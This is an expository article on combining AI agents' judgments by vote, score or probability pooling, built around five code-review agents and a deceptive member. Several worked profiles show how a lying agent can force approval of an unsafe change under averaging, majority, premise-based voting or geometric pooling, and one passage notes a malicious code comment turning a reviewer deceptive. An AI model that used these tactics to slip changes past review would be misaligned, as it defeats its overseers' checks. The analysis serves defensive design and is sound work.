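# Combining AI Agents' Judgments by Probability, Score or Vote, and What One Deceptive Agent Can Do

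## Votes, scores and probabilities, and the problem of one deceptive agent

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' separate judgments on a question into one group judgment. In its best-known early example, from 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on about 800 guesses of the weight of an ox at an English country fair. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recounts that the guesses varied a great deal, but the middle one was 1,207 pounds, close to the ox's actual weight of 1,198.

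The same problem now arises among AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. Developers often ask several agents the same question, hoping their errors will cancel out, and then need a procedure for combining the answers. The choice of procedure becomes a matter of security if one agent may be working towards its own outcome. Which procedures withstand such an agent, and how much accuracy and consistency do we lose by using them?

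### What the agents submit

Suppose five AI agents review a change to a program's code and must decide whether it is safe. Each submits a report, which may be a vote, a score or a probability. The profile is the list of reports, and the aggregation rule is the fixed procedure that turns a profile into one collective result. The group approves the change if the result reaches the threshold of 0.5.

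In a vote, each agent approves or rejects, and the majority decides. Voting works even for options that have no order or scale, but an agent that is 51% sure casts the same vote as one that is 99% sure. When agents vote on several connected questions, the majority's answers can also contradict one another even if each agent's own answers are consistent.

A score is a number on a scale, such as 0 to 10 for the safety of the change, and the usual rule takes the mean of the scores (divided by ten if the threshold is 0.5). Scores preserve the strength of an opinion, but agents may use the scale differently, so one agent's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. Dietrich and List add that averaging makes sense only if the scale is not arbitrary. If experts could measure an earthquake's severity equally well on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their estimates would depend on which scale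 they picked. The median, which is the middle score when the scores are sorted, requires only that the scores can be ranked.

A probability is also a number on a scale, but its meaning is fixed. If an agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the changes it rates 0.9 safe will be safe, and anyone with a record of outcomes can check this. Probabilities also obey mathematical laws. For example, an agent that gives 0.9 to "safe" must give 0.1 to "unsafe". The combining rule returns a probability for the group, and the threshold converts that probability into a decision.

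In practice, scores and probabilities can be hard to tell apart. *RealSec-bench* (2026), a test of whether language models write secure code, has a panel of models rate each piece of code from 0.0 (safe) to 1.0 (confirmed vulnerability). The ratings use the same scale as probabilities, but a 0.5 could mean either an even chance of a serious flaw or near-certainty about a minor one.

### What groups of language models use

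Early systems mostly let one designated agent decide or adopted the answer with the most votes. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems in which language models work together and found that most used one of these two methods. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, similarly found that systems used majority voting, a judge, or discussion until nobody objects. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) still describes votes and designated judges as typical. Giving a judge the final decision is technically a dictatorship, a rule whose result always equals the report of one fixed member, however many advisers that member hears. If the deceptive agent is the judge, the other agents give no protection.

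The type of answer often determines how agents' judgments are combined. Tillmann describes a system whose agents vote when they choose among responses and average their scores when the task requires a number. There are many ways to vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision procedures in debates between agents, including a ballot on which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the candidate answers. They also tested approval voting, where an agent may approve as many answers as it likes. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the models tended to agree and often approved every answer.

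Some systems attach a confidence score to each vote. *AgentFugue* (2026) compares a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by each agent's self-reported confidence, and with a rule that adopts the most confident agent's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also includes a confidence-weighted vote among its procedures.

Panels of language models that grade work often use averages. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of smaller models in 2024 and took the arithmetic mean of their scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) objects that they gave no reason for using the mean and did not consider how it might fail. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot set the score. A comparison over 168,383 three-judge observations from that test found that, on the two dimensions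 that call for the most professional judgment, using the mean instead would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

Forecasting systems pool probabilities. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) averages the probabilities of several models, or the logarithms of their odds, with coefficients learned from past forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the median of five forecasts sampled from one model to limit the effect of outliers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared three ways to combine ten forecasts: the mean, the median, and the mean after dropping the highest and lowest. Their error scores ranged only from 0.1138 to 0.1142. None of the ten forecasts came from a deceptive agent, so the comparison doesn't show which rule to use against one.

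Systems that check code, the task of the five agents, use almost every one of these methods:

- *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes four agents that return pass, warning or fail, each with a confidence. The system combines them by a weighted vote, in which the security agent holds 0.45 of the weight and the style agent 0.05, or by union, where one agent's alarm is enough.
- *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) describes a system that adds up weighted scores and derives a deployment decision from them.
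- *RealSec-bench* passes its panel's scores to a final judge, which may overrule them.
- *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that several independent agents must all agree before a change goes through.

Under unanimity or union, a single honest objector stops a bad change whatever the deceiver reports, but a deceiver can also block every good change.

### One deceptive member, two profiles

A deceptive member of a group reports whatever moves the result towards its own goal, regardless of what it believes. A merely mistaken agent's errors serve no goal and may fall on either side of the truth. The deceptive member's goal can come from someone else. *The End of Code Review* warns that a malicious comment in the code could instruct a reviewing agent to approve a change it should block. That reviewer would then act as a deceptive member even if its developers built it well.

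Suppose the change is unsafe and the deceptive agent wants it approved. Each agent reports a probability that the change is safe. If the group votes instead, each honest agent approves when its probability is at least 0.5. Two example sets of probabilities are enough to show that the procedures can lead to different decisions.

| | Honest reports | Deceiver | Mean | Result by mean | Votes to approve | Result by vote |
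|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 0.40, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 1 | 0.52 | approve | 1 of 5 | reject |
| Profile B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 | 1 | 0.45 | reject | 3 of 5 | approve |

If the deceiver believed the change had a 0.05 chance of being safe and reported that, the mean would be 0.33 in profile A and 0.26 in profile B, and the vote would reject the change in both profiles. So the lie alone reverses the decision under the mean in A and under the vote in B.

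This happens because a vote discards how strongly each agent favours or opposes the change. In profile A, all four honest agents lean mildly against it. Their votes count as full rejections, which one false vote cannot outweigh, but when the scores are averaged, one extreme report is enough to push the mean over the threshold. In profile B, two honest agents barely favour the change and two strongly reject it. Their votes tie, so the deceiver decides the outcome, whereas the two low scores keep the mean below the threshold despite the deceiver's report.

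With five members and a threshold of 0.5, a deceiver can force approval through the mean whenever the four honest reports sum to at least 1.5, an average of 0.375. It can force approval through the vote whenever at least two of the honest agents vote to approve. Neither condition implies the other, so neither procedure is safer in every case. If the honest reports are 0.55, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40, the deceiver can force approval under both.

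Weighting votes by self-reported confidence does not improve on the plain majority. Suppose an honest agent's confidence is the probability it gives its own answer, so that a report of 0.40 is a rejection with confidence 0.60. The weighted votes then reject the change in profile A by 2.40 to 1.00 and approve it in profile B by 2.10 to 1.85, as the plain majority does. Following the most confident agent does worse, because the deceiver claims full confidence and gets its way in both profiles.

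### What the deceiver may know

When reports are combined by mean or majority vote, a deceiver seeking approval can choose its best report without knowing the others. A higher number can only raise the mean, and a vote to approve can only help approval, so the most extreme report is never worse than a milder one. Seeing the honest reports can still help the deceiver hide. In profile A, it can submit 0.90, just enough to bring the mean to 0.5, and look less like an outlier. In profile B, it can see that no permitted report is high enough, because it would need to submit 1.25.

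How much a deceptive agent sees of the other agents' judgments depends on the design. In Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, agents exchanged messages for several rounds before voting, while the code checkers in *Recall Without Discrimination* work in parallel. Theorists often assume the worst case. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) assume that a strategic user knows all the data everyone else has submitted.

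Hiding the other reports has theoretical support as a defence, but it does little to stop a deceptive reviewer from voting for what it wants. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied elections in which a manipulator knows all, some or none of the information about the other votes. When it knows nothing, many common voting rules give it no false ballot that is sure to do at least as well as its true one and sometimes better. But a "true" ballot in their model is one that states what the voter wants. A deceptive reviewer wants approval, so its true ballot is the one that does the harm.

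It matters more whether the deceptive agent knows how the group combines reports. A report of 1 shifts the mean of five reports by a limited amount, and in a vote it counts no more than a report of 0.5. But if the group multiplies probabilities, a report of 1 can decide the result by itself.

### Incentives and worst cases

Researchers hold aggregation rules to two standards of resistance, and a rule can meet one while it fails the other.

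A rule is strategyproof if no member can bring the result closer to what it wants by misreporting what it wants. The mean is not strategyproof. For example, a sincere agent that believes 0.60 and wants the group to say 0.60 could take the deceiver's place in profile A, alongside the same four honest reports. Reporting 0.60 would give a mean of 0.44, while reporting 1 would give 0.52, which is closer to its view. The agent gains by exaggerating even though it has no hidden aim. Dietrich and List observe that any member who finds the average too low can gain in this way. A majority vote on a single yes-or-no question is strategyproof, because an agent that wants approval can do no better than vote for it. Dietrich and List show that the median is also strategyproof when the reports are numbers.

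The worst-case bound is a limit on the damage that a given number of members can do by reporting anything they like, whatever their motive. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way "Byzantine". On a scale from 0 to 1, one member out of *n* can move the mean by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.2 in a group of five. On a scale with no upper end, one member can raise the mean by any amount. In a vote among five, one false vote changes the count by one, and it is pivotal, meaning that it alone decides the outcome, only if the other four split evenly. *RoPoLL* cites the standard result that yes-or-no votes tolerate any share of corrupt members below one half. That result requires the honest members to agree, which they do in profile A but not in profile B.

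Profile B also shows that strategyproofness gives little protection against a deceiver. The majority vote is strategyproof there, but the unsafe change is still approved. The deceiver wanted approval and voted for it, so its ballot reports its preference truthfully. The ballot also implies a false judgment that the code is safe, but strategyproofness sets no condition on that judgment. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) distinguishes a member's opportunity to manipulate, which depends on its judgments, from its incentive to manipulate, which depends on its preferences. One important case in the paper is a member that prefers collective judgments closer to its own, a preference that a deceptive member doesn't have.

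*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) states that its strategyproof mechanisms work for rational agents but may not withstand malicious ones whose goals go beyond self-interest. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the worst-case approach, in turn, usually assumes a large honest majority, and that this assumption fails if most participants have reasons to distort their answers.

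For a group with one deceiver, then, the worst-case bound is the relevant standard for judging the damage. Strategyproofness matters for how the other four agents report once they suspect a liar. In profile A, a single honest agent could restore the rejection by reporting 0 instead of 0.40, which would lower the mean to 0.44. The decision would be right, but the mean would include both the original lie and a second one told to offset it, so nobody could read it as an estimate of how safe the code is.

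## Voting on connected questions and what a false vote can change

A verdict on a code change usually depends on answers to narrower questions, and a group can vote on those too. Suppose three agents judge whether a change is secure and whether it is correct, meaning that it does what its author intended. The developers require the group to approve a change if and only if it is both secure and correct. The agents judge as follows.

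| | Secure? | Correct? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every agent follows the developers' rule, but the majority's answers violate it. Two of the three agents call the change secure, two call it correct, and two want to reject it. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because the majorities on security and correctness are different pairs of agents. Only agent 1 belongs to both, so only agent 1 votes to approve the change.

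With three questions, the majority's answers can support a conclusion that every voter rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee answers no to a different question and yes to the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a majority answers yes to each question.

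### From courts to groups in general

The dilemma comes from the study of American courts with several judges. In a 1993 example by the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, one finds a contract but no breach, and one finds a breach but no valid contract. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the whole case, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and renamed it the discursive dilemma.

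Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, argues that the discursive dilemma is a different problem from the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two ways of reaching a verdict. In List and Pettit's discursive dilemma, the judges also vote on the legal rule, and the problem is that the winning propositions contradict one another. Mongin doubts that a court should vote on the law it applies. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice between writing the approval rule into the program and asking the agents to judge the rule too.

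### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some other way of combining the votes would avoid the contradiction. They proved that none does if it meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The aggregation rule gives a result for every combination of judgments the members might hold, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** If members swap ballots, the result stays the same, so nobody's vote has special weight.
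- **Systematicity.** The group's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgments is "rational" here if it is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem is that if a group has to judge two unrelated claims, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction, no aggregation rule meeting the three conditions always produces rational group judgments.

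The three code reviewers show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. "Secure", "correct" and "do not approve" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not secure", "not correct" and "approve", which is also a contradiction. List and Pettit's proof covers larger odd-sized groups by adding members in balanced pairs. The proof is simpler for even-sized groups. If half the members accept the conjunction and half reject it, the group must accept both the conjunction and its negation, or neither.

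List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the condition most open to dispute. Mongin goes further, arguing that its only advantages are technical, since it forbids a group to treat propositions differently because of what they mean. Anonymity matters little, because Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that the impossibility remains even if the group requires only that no member be a dictator. Averaging probabilities can satisfy similar axioms without contradiction, but the dilemma can return when a threshold converts the averages into yes-or-no answers.

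### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Two procedures avoid the contradiction by putting only some of the questions to a vote. Under premise-based voting, the agents vote on "secure" and "correct", and the group derives its verdict from the results. With the votes in the table above, the group approves the change. Under conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on approval. With the same votes, the group rejects the change and takes no position on whether it is secure or correct.

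Pettit prefers voting on the premises because outsiders can then contest the specific reasons the group has publicly endorsed. But premise-based voting also gives members a reason to lie. Suppose agent 3 thinks the change is correct but insecure, and its only goal is to get the change rejected.

1. Agents 1 and 2 both vote "secure", so that premise passes whatever agent 3 does.
2. On "correct", agent 1 votes yes and agent 2 votes no, so agent 3 is pivotal.
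3. If agent 3 votes yes, as it believes, both premises pass and the group approves the change.
4. If agent 3 falsely votes no, "correct" fails and the group rejects the change.

Agent 2 could do the same with a false vote on security. Under conclusion-based voting, neither agent can gain from voting falsely. Agent 3 already votes to reject, and its only alternative is to approve, which could only help the side it opposes.

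In this example, the agent that votes falsely has a sincere view of the change. Agent 1 could instead be a deceptive member that believes the change is neither secure nor correct but wants the group to approve it. If it voted as it believes, both premises would fail by two votes to one. If it votes yes on both, the group's votes match those in the table. Premise-based voting then approves a change that both honest agents reject, while conclusion-based voting rejects it by two to one.

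A larger honest majority may not help. In a group of five, suppose two honest agents find the change secure but incorrect, and the other two find it correct but insecure. If the deceiver votes yes on both questions, each premise passes by three votes to two, and the group approves a change that all four honest agents want to reject.

A deceiver that can force approval through a vote on the conclusion can also force it through votes on the premises, because any honest agent that approves the change accepts both premises. The reverse is not true, as the group of five shows. Blocking a good change is easier through a vote on the conclusion. In a group of five, the deceiver then needs two honest agents that reject the change for any reason, while with votes on the premises it needs two that reject the same premise. Voting on the conclusion is therefore safer if the main danger is a bad change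 getting through, and voting on the premises is safer if the main danger is an agent blocking good ones.

### Which rules leave no opening for a false vote

In the published version of *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List identified which aggregation rules are open to this kind of lie. By their definition, a member can manipulate a rule on a proposition if the group's answer differs from the member's own judgment and the member could bring the group's answer into line with it by submitting different judgments. A rule is non-manipulable if no member can do this, whatever judgments the members hold.

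Their first main result is that, under universal domain, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. Independence is weaker than systematicity because it allows a different threshold for each proposition. Monotonicity means that extra support for an accepted proposition never causes the group to reject it.

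These two properties are enough to make a rule non-manipulable. If a rule is independent, a false vote on some other proposition cannot change the group's answer on the one a member cares about. If it is also monotonic, a false vote on that proposition can only push the answer away from the member's own judgment. A non-manipulable rule must also be independent. If a member could change the group's answer on approval by changing its votes on other propositions, its own judgment on approval would stay the same and so would disagree with one of the two answers. A member facing that answer could manipulate the rule by submitting the other ballot. Premise-based voting can be manipulated this way, because the group's verdict switches between Agent 3's true and false ballots even though both oppose approval.

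The second main result, which is much less encouraging, concerns connected agendas. An agenda is the set of propositions on which a group votes, and it is connected if each proposition leads to every other through a chain of inferences, perhaps with the help of further propositions on the agenda. For example, "secure" leads to "approve" once "correct" and the approval rule are given. Dietrich and List prove that, on such an agenda, a dictatorship is the only voting rule that is non-manipulable, has universal domain, always produces complete and consistent judgments, and leaves no proposition certain in advance to pass or fail unless logic alone settles it. In the proof, any coalition that can carry one proposition can carry all of them. The members shared by two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition, so repeatedly narrowing the coalitions down in this way eventually leaves one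 member.

If the agents vote on the approval rule itself, the agenda is connected and the theorem applies. If the developers fix the rule, the agenda is not connected. "Not secure" then leads to "do not approve" and, if "correct" is given, back to "not secure", but no chain leads from a negative judgment to a positive one. In that case there is one way to avoid a dictator, which is for the group to accept "secure", "correct" or "approve" only if every agent does, and otherwise to accept the negation. The group's judgments are complete, and they are consistent because all agents accept "approve" exactly when all of them accept both premises.

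The conditions for voting thresholds in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) imply that unanimity is the only suitable non-manipulable rule that gives the agents equal weight. Under unanimity, a single deceiver can block every good change.

### Gibbard and Satterthwaite

The dictatorship result resembles an earlier one about elections that pick one winner from voters' rankings of the candidates. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, only a dictatorship is strategyproof. Under plurality voting, for instance, supporters of a hopeless candidate often do better to vote for their second choice. A majority vote on a single code change is strategyproof because there are only two options.

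Rankings can also give rise to the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents rank three patches from best to worst. The first ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) treat each comparison, such as "x is better than y", as a proposition. The requirement that preferences not form a cycle then has the same role as the approval rule.

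Dietrich and List's theorem also covers such rankings. Unlike Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, it concerns the group's whole ranking instead of just a winner. It also has members submit only their judgments, which do not reveal what they want or how they would rank the other possible results.

### Opportunities and incentives

For this reason Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. Agent 3 has an opportunity under premise-based voting, since a false vote on correctness would produce the rejection it believes is right. If agent 3 cares only about the verdict, which Dietrich and List call having outcome-oriented preferences, it also has an incentive to cast that vote. If it cares only about the group's judgments on the premises, it has no such incentive, because the false vote would make the group deny a premise that agent 3 believes. Dietrich and List prove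 that premise-based voting is strategyproof for such reason-oriented members. If members may care about any of the propositions, and always prefer group judgments closer to their own, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is non-manipulable.

All of these members want the group to agree with them about something. Dietrich and List also describe one who does not, an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because a tax depends on the answer. This member is deceptive in the sense used here. Even a dictatorship is not strategyproof for such members, because a dictator of this kind would announce the false judgment. If members may want anything, honest judgments are always the best choice only under a rule that ignores the ballots, because whenever one ballot can change the result, some possible member will prefer the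 changed result and lie to get it.

The honest agents may respond with false votes of their own. Dietrich and List show that if all members care only about the outcome, premise-based and conclusion-based voting lead to the same verdict in equilibrium, where each member uses a strategy that is never worse than any other, whatever the rest do. A member that wants a rejection can safely vote no on every premise, and one that wants approval can vote yes on every premise. The tally on each premise then matches the tally on the conclusion. In the group of five, the four honest agents outvote the deceiver on both premises, and the bad change fails.

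The verdict is right, but the recorded votes misstate the reasons for it. Four agents voted that the change was insecure and four that it was incorrect, but in each case only two of them believed it. A developer who used the votes to decide what to repair first would be misled. The result also depends on agents that care only about the verdict and are willing to lie for it. Agents that answer each question as asked remain vulnerable to the deceiver.

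### Ways around the impossibility

Conclusion-based voting is one solution if the group doesn't need judgments on the premises. A deployment system that needs only a yes or a no loses little by using it, but a system that must also show a programmer what to fix would need another source of reasons, perhaps each agent's comments, passed on without combining them.

Another possibility is to require more than a simple majority. In the paper on quota rules, Dietrich and List consider groups that accept any proposition, including a negation, only if at least *m* of the *n* members accept it. They prove that the group's judgments are always consistent exactly when

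*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*.

Here *z* is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. With the approval rule fixed, "secure", "correct" and "do not approve" form such a set, so *z* = 3. For five agents, *m* must exceed 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33, so at least four must agree.

A threshold of four votes is enough to prevent a contradiction. Each agent is consistent, so it must deny at least one of the three propositions, and the five agents together make at least five denials. If each proposition had four supporters, there would be at most three denials. With a threshold of three votes, there could be six, so a contradiction is possible.

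Supermajority rules are independent and monotonic, so they are non-manipulable too. In the group of five, they also prevent the deceiver from getting the change approved. "Secure" and "correct" each get three of the four votes required, while "do not approve" gets exactly four. The group therefore rejects the change without deciding whether it is secure or correct.

A threshold this high leaves many questions undecided. If three honest agents favour approval and one opposes it, the deceiver can vote no and prevent the group from reaching a decision. Even without a deceiver, the group may fail to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose one agent denies only that the change is secure, another denies only that it is correct, and three accept both. Each premise then passes with four votes, but approval gets only three. Longer checklists require higher thresholds. With four premises instead of two,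 *z* rises to 5, so a group of five has to be unanimous.

Some groups vote on propositions one at a time and accept whatever their earlier results imply. This keeps the judgments consistent, but the order can decide the outcome. If the three original agents vote on "secure" and then "correct", they approve the change. If they vote on approval first, they reject it. If they then vote on security, the majority says yes, so they must infer that the change is incorrect. If they vote on correctness second instead, they must infer that the change is insecure. Dietrich and List prove that, under minor technical conditions, sequential rules are strategyproof only if the order never affects the outcome. A deceptive agent that controls the order could get the outcome it wants without casting a false vote.

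The last way around the problem depends on how the members disagree. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting introduces no inconsistency if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. This would happen if reviewers differed only in strictness. A lenient agent might call a change secure and correct, a moderate one secure but incorrect, and a strict one neither. If the number of members is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question, so it is as consistent as that member. List and Pettit mention discussion as a way to bring views closer together, but they cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason for doubt.

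This offers little protection against a deceiver, because the condition has to hold for the votes the members actually cast. In the group of five, the four honest agents can be placed on a line, with those who call the change secure but not correct at one end and those who call it correct but not secure at the other. If the deceiver reported its true belief that the change is neither, it would go in the middle, and the majority would reject the change without contradicting itself. With its two false votes, the five agents can no longer be placed on a line, and the dilemma returns.

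### Which procedure finds the truth more often

Manipulation is only one consideration, and premise-based voting has an advantage in accuracy when everyone is honest. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument* (2004), compared the two procedures in a model based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, above one half, and all errors are independent. The two premises are equally likely to be true and do not depend on each other. For five agents that are right 70% of the time on each premise, their formulas give these chances of a correct verdict:

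| Chance that each premise is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Voting on the premises does better over most of the range Bovens and Rabinowicz examined. Voting on the conclusion can do better when the group is small, the voters are not very reliable and the premises are seldom both true. This is because a voter can reject a bad change for the wrong reason. For example, an agent that mistakes a secure but incorrect change for an insecure but correct one will still vote against it. If a verdict counts as correct only when the reasons are also right, premise-based voting always does better. In the example, the majority votes on both premises are correct 70% of the time, but more than half of the agents are individually right about both premises only 48% of the time.

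The totals in the table also combine two kinds of error, wrong rejections and wrong approvals. When a change is both secure and correct, premise-based voting wrongly rejects it 30% of the time and conclusion-based voting 52% of the time. When only one of these premises holds, premise-based voting wrongly approves the change 14% of the time and conclusion-based voting 7% of the time.

Replacing one of the five agents with a deceiver that always votes for approval raises those rates of wrongful approval to 32% and 20%. If neither premise holds, the group still wrongly approves 12% of the time when it votes on the premises and 4% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. These figures assume that the four honest agents err independently, which may well not be true if they are built on the same language model.

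## Averaging or multiplying the agents' probabilities

The three code reviewers contradict themselves as a group only because every answer must be yes or no. If we count each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, and average them, the group gives 2/3 to "secure", 2/3 to "correct" and 1/3 to "approve". These figures are coherent, because two claims that each have a 2/3 chance of being true can have a 1/3 chance of both being true.

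Theorists call combining probabilities "opinion pooling". Averaging is the most familiar method, but some systems multiply the agents' probabilities instead. Multiplying makes better use of certain kinds of evidence, but it also gives a deceptive agent far more power.

### Three formulas

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three methods for combining probabilities. Let *P*₁(*x*) to *P*ₙ(*x*) be the probabilities that *n* agents give to *x*, a possible state of the world such as "secure but not correct".

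- **Linear pooling** takes the weighted average: *P*(*x*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*x*).
- **Geometric pooling** raises each probability to the power of the agent's weight and multiplies the results: *P*(*x*) = *c* · *P*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ · … · *P*ₙ(*x*)^*w*ₙ.
- **Multiplicative pooling** multiplies the probabilities at full strength: *P*(*x*) = *c* · *P*₀(*x*) · *P*₁(*x*) · … · *P*ₙ(*x*).

In the first two formulas the weights sum to 1, so equal weights are 1/*n* each. The constant *c* rescales the results so that the probabilities of all states sum to 1. *P*₀ corrects for what the agents believed before they saw any private evidence, and it has no effect if they started with equal probabilities for every state.

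For a yes-or-no question, the last two formulas are easier to follow in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Multiplicative pooling without a correction multiplies the agents' odds. Geometric pooling with equal weights takes the *n*th root of that product, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. If five agents all report 0.8, which is odds of 4, linear and geometric pooling both return 0.8, but multiplicative pooling returns odds of 4⁵ = 1,024, or a probability of 0.999.

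At a threshold of 0.5, these two versions always give the same decision, because a product of odds exceeds 1 exactly when its *n*th root does. They differ only in how confident the group appears.

Geometric pooling can also merge whole distributions. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), two agents received conflicting hints about a coin's bias, and each produced a distribution for the probability of heads. The distributions had means of 0.533 and 0.429, and their geometric pool had a mean of 0.477.

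### Why averages escape the dictator

Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with more than two possible states, only linear pooling satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all members hold the same opinions, the group hold them too. With just two states, such as "safe" and "unsafe", other rules also satisfy both axioms, including geometric pooling.

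Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, show that nearly the same axioms lead to the dictatorships of voting theory. They keep independence and add consensus preservation, which requires the group to be certain of anything that every member is certain of. Their theorem covers connected agendas that include at least three mutually exclusive propositions, one of which must be true. On these agendas, every rule that satisfies both axioms is linear, whether members submit probabilities or yes-or-no judgments, and the only linear rules for yes-or-no judgments are dictatorships.

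Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.2 is the only one to accept a proposition. A linear rule then returns 0.2, which is a valid probability but not a yes or a no. If the result must always be 0 or 1, each agent's weight must also be 0 or 1, and since the weights sum to 1, one agent must have all the weight. When the result can be any probability, several agents can share the weight.

Finer reports are therefore not enough if the group's answer must be coarse. Dietrich and List cite a 2012 result by Bradley and Wagner on probabilities restricted to a grid, such as multiples of a tenth. Under certain conditions, the only rules on such a grid that satisfy independence and unanimity preservation are again dictatorships.

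The theorem also covers agendas on which the developers fix the approval rule, provided the consensus axiom is strengthened to require the group to respect any conditional claim that every member's judgments allow. Unanimous voting had escaped the dictatorship result on these agendas, but it fails the stronger axiom. All three reviewers' judgments allow the claim "if the change is not correct, it is secure", since agent 2 calls the change secure and the other two call it correct. Unanimous voting accepts neither premise, so it violates this claim, and only dictatorships remain. For probabilities, the result is again linear pooling.

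Averaging also removes the cycle in the three agents' rankings of patches. The group gives probability 2/3 to each of "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x". These probabilities are coherent because they match the chances of each statement being true in a ranking drawn at random from the three. Dietrich and List call this an escape from Arrow's theorem, the classic impossibility result for rankings, but one that is perhaps practical only in special cases.

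None of these theorems restricts a vote on a single yes-or-no question. For example, a majority vote on whether a change is safe satisfies both axioms without a dictator.

### For and against treating each question separately

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the members' evidence. It gives each member a fixed share of influence, settles each issue by the members' opinions on that issue, and lets a group divide a large problem into separate questions. It also prevents agenda manipulation, since nobody can change the group's probability for one event by adding or removing others.

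With geometric pooling, an event's probability can change depending on how finely the alternatives are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), describe two people who both give a 0.5 chance to a dry day but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over only "rain" and "no rain" gives a dry day a probability of 0.5. Listing heavy and light rain separately raises it to about 0.51, because geometric pooling lowers the probability of states on which members disagree.

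A deceiver can use this effect while seeming to agree with everyone. Suppose four honest agents each give 0.20 to "safe", 0.79 to "flaw in the login code" and 0.01 to "flaw elsewhere". The deceiver also gives 0.20 to "safe", but gives one in a million to the login flaw and the rest to a flaw elsewhere. All five agents say the change is probably unsafe, yet the geometric pool gives "safe" a probability of 0.72. A linear pool gives 0.20, because its probability for "safe" depends only on the agents' probabilities for "safe". The usual arguments for this independence don't include its security benefit.

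There are also good objections to independence. Dietrich and List argue, for example, that it would be odd to estimate the chance of a compound event such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" without looking at what the members think of blizzards and interest rates separately. Their argument is weaker for a short agenda that contains only questions of real interest.

Another objection to linear pooling is that it can create correlations that no agent believes in. Suppose two agents both treat security and correctness as independent. The first gives each a probability of 0.9, and so gives 0.81 to both. The second gives each 0.1, and so gives 0.01 to both. The linear pool gives 0.5 to each but 0.41 to both, whereas independence would require 0.25. Geometric pooling returns 0.25 here, but Dietrich and List note that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling preserves shared judgments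 of independence in every case. They also doubt that a group should preserve such judgments when the independence is accidental.

### Shared and private evidence

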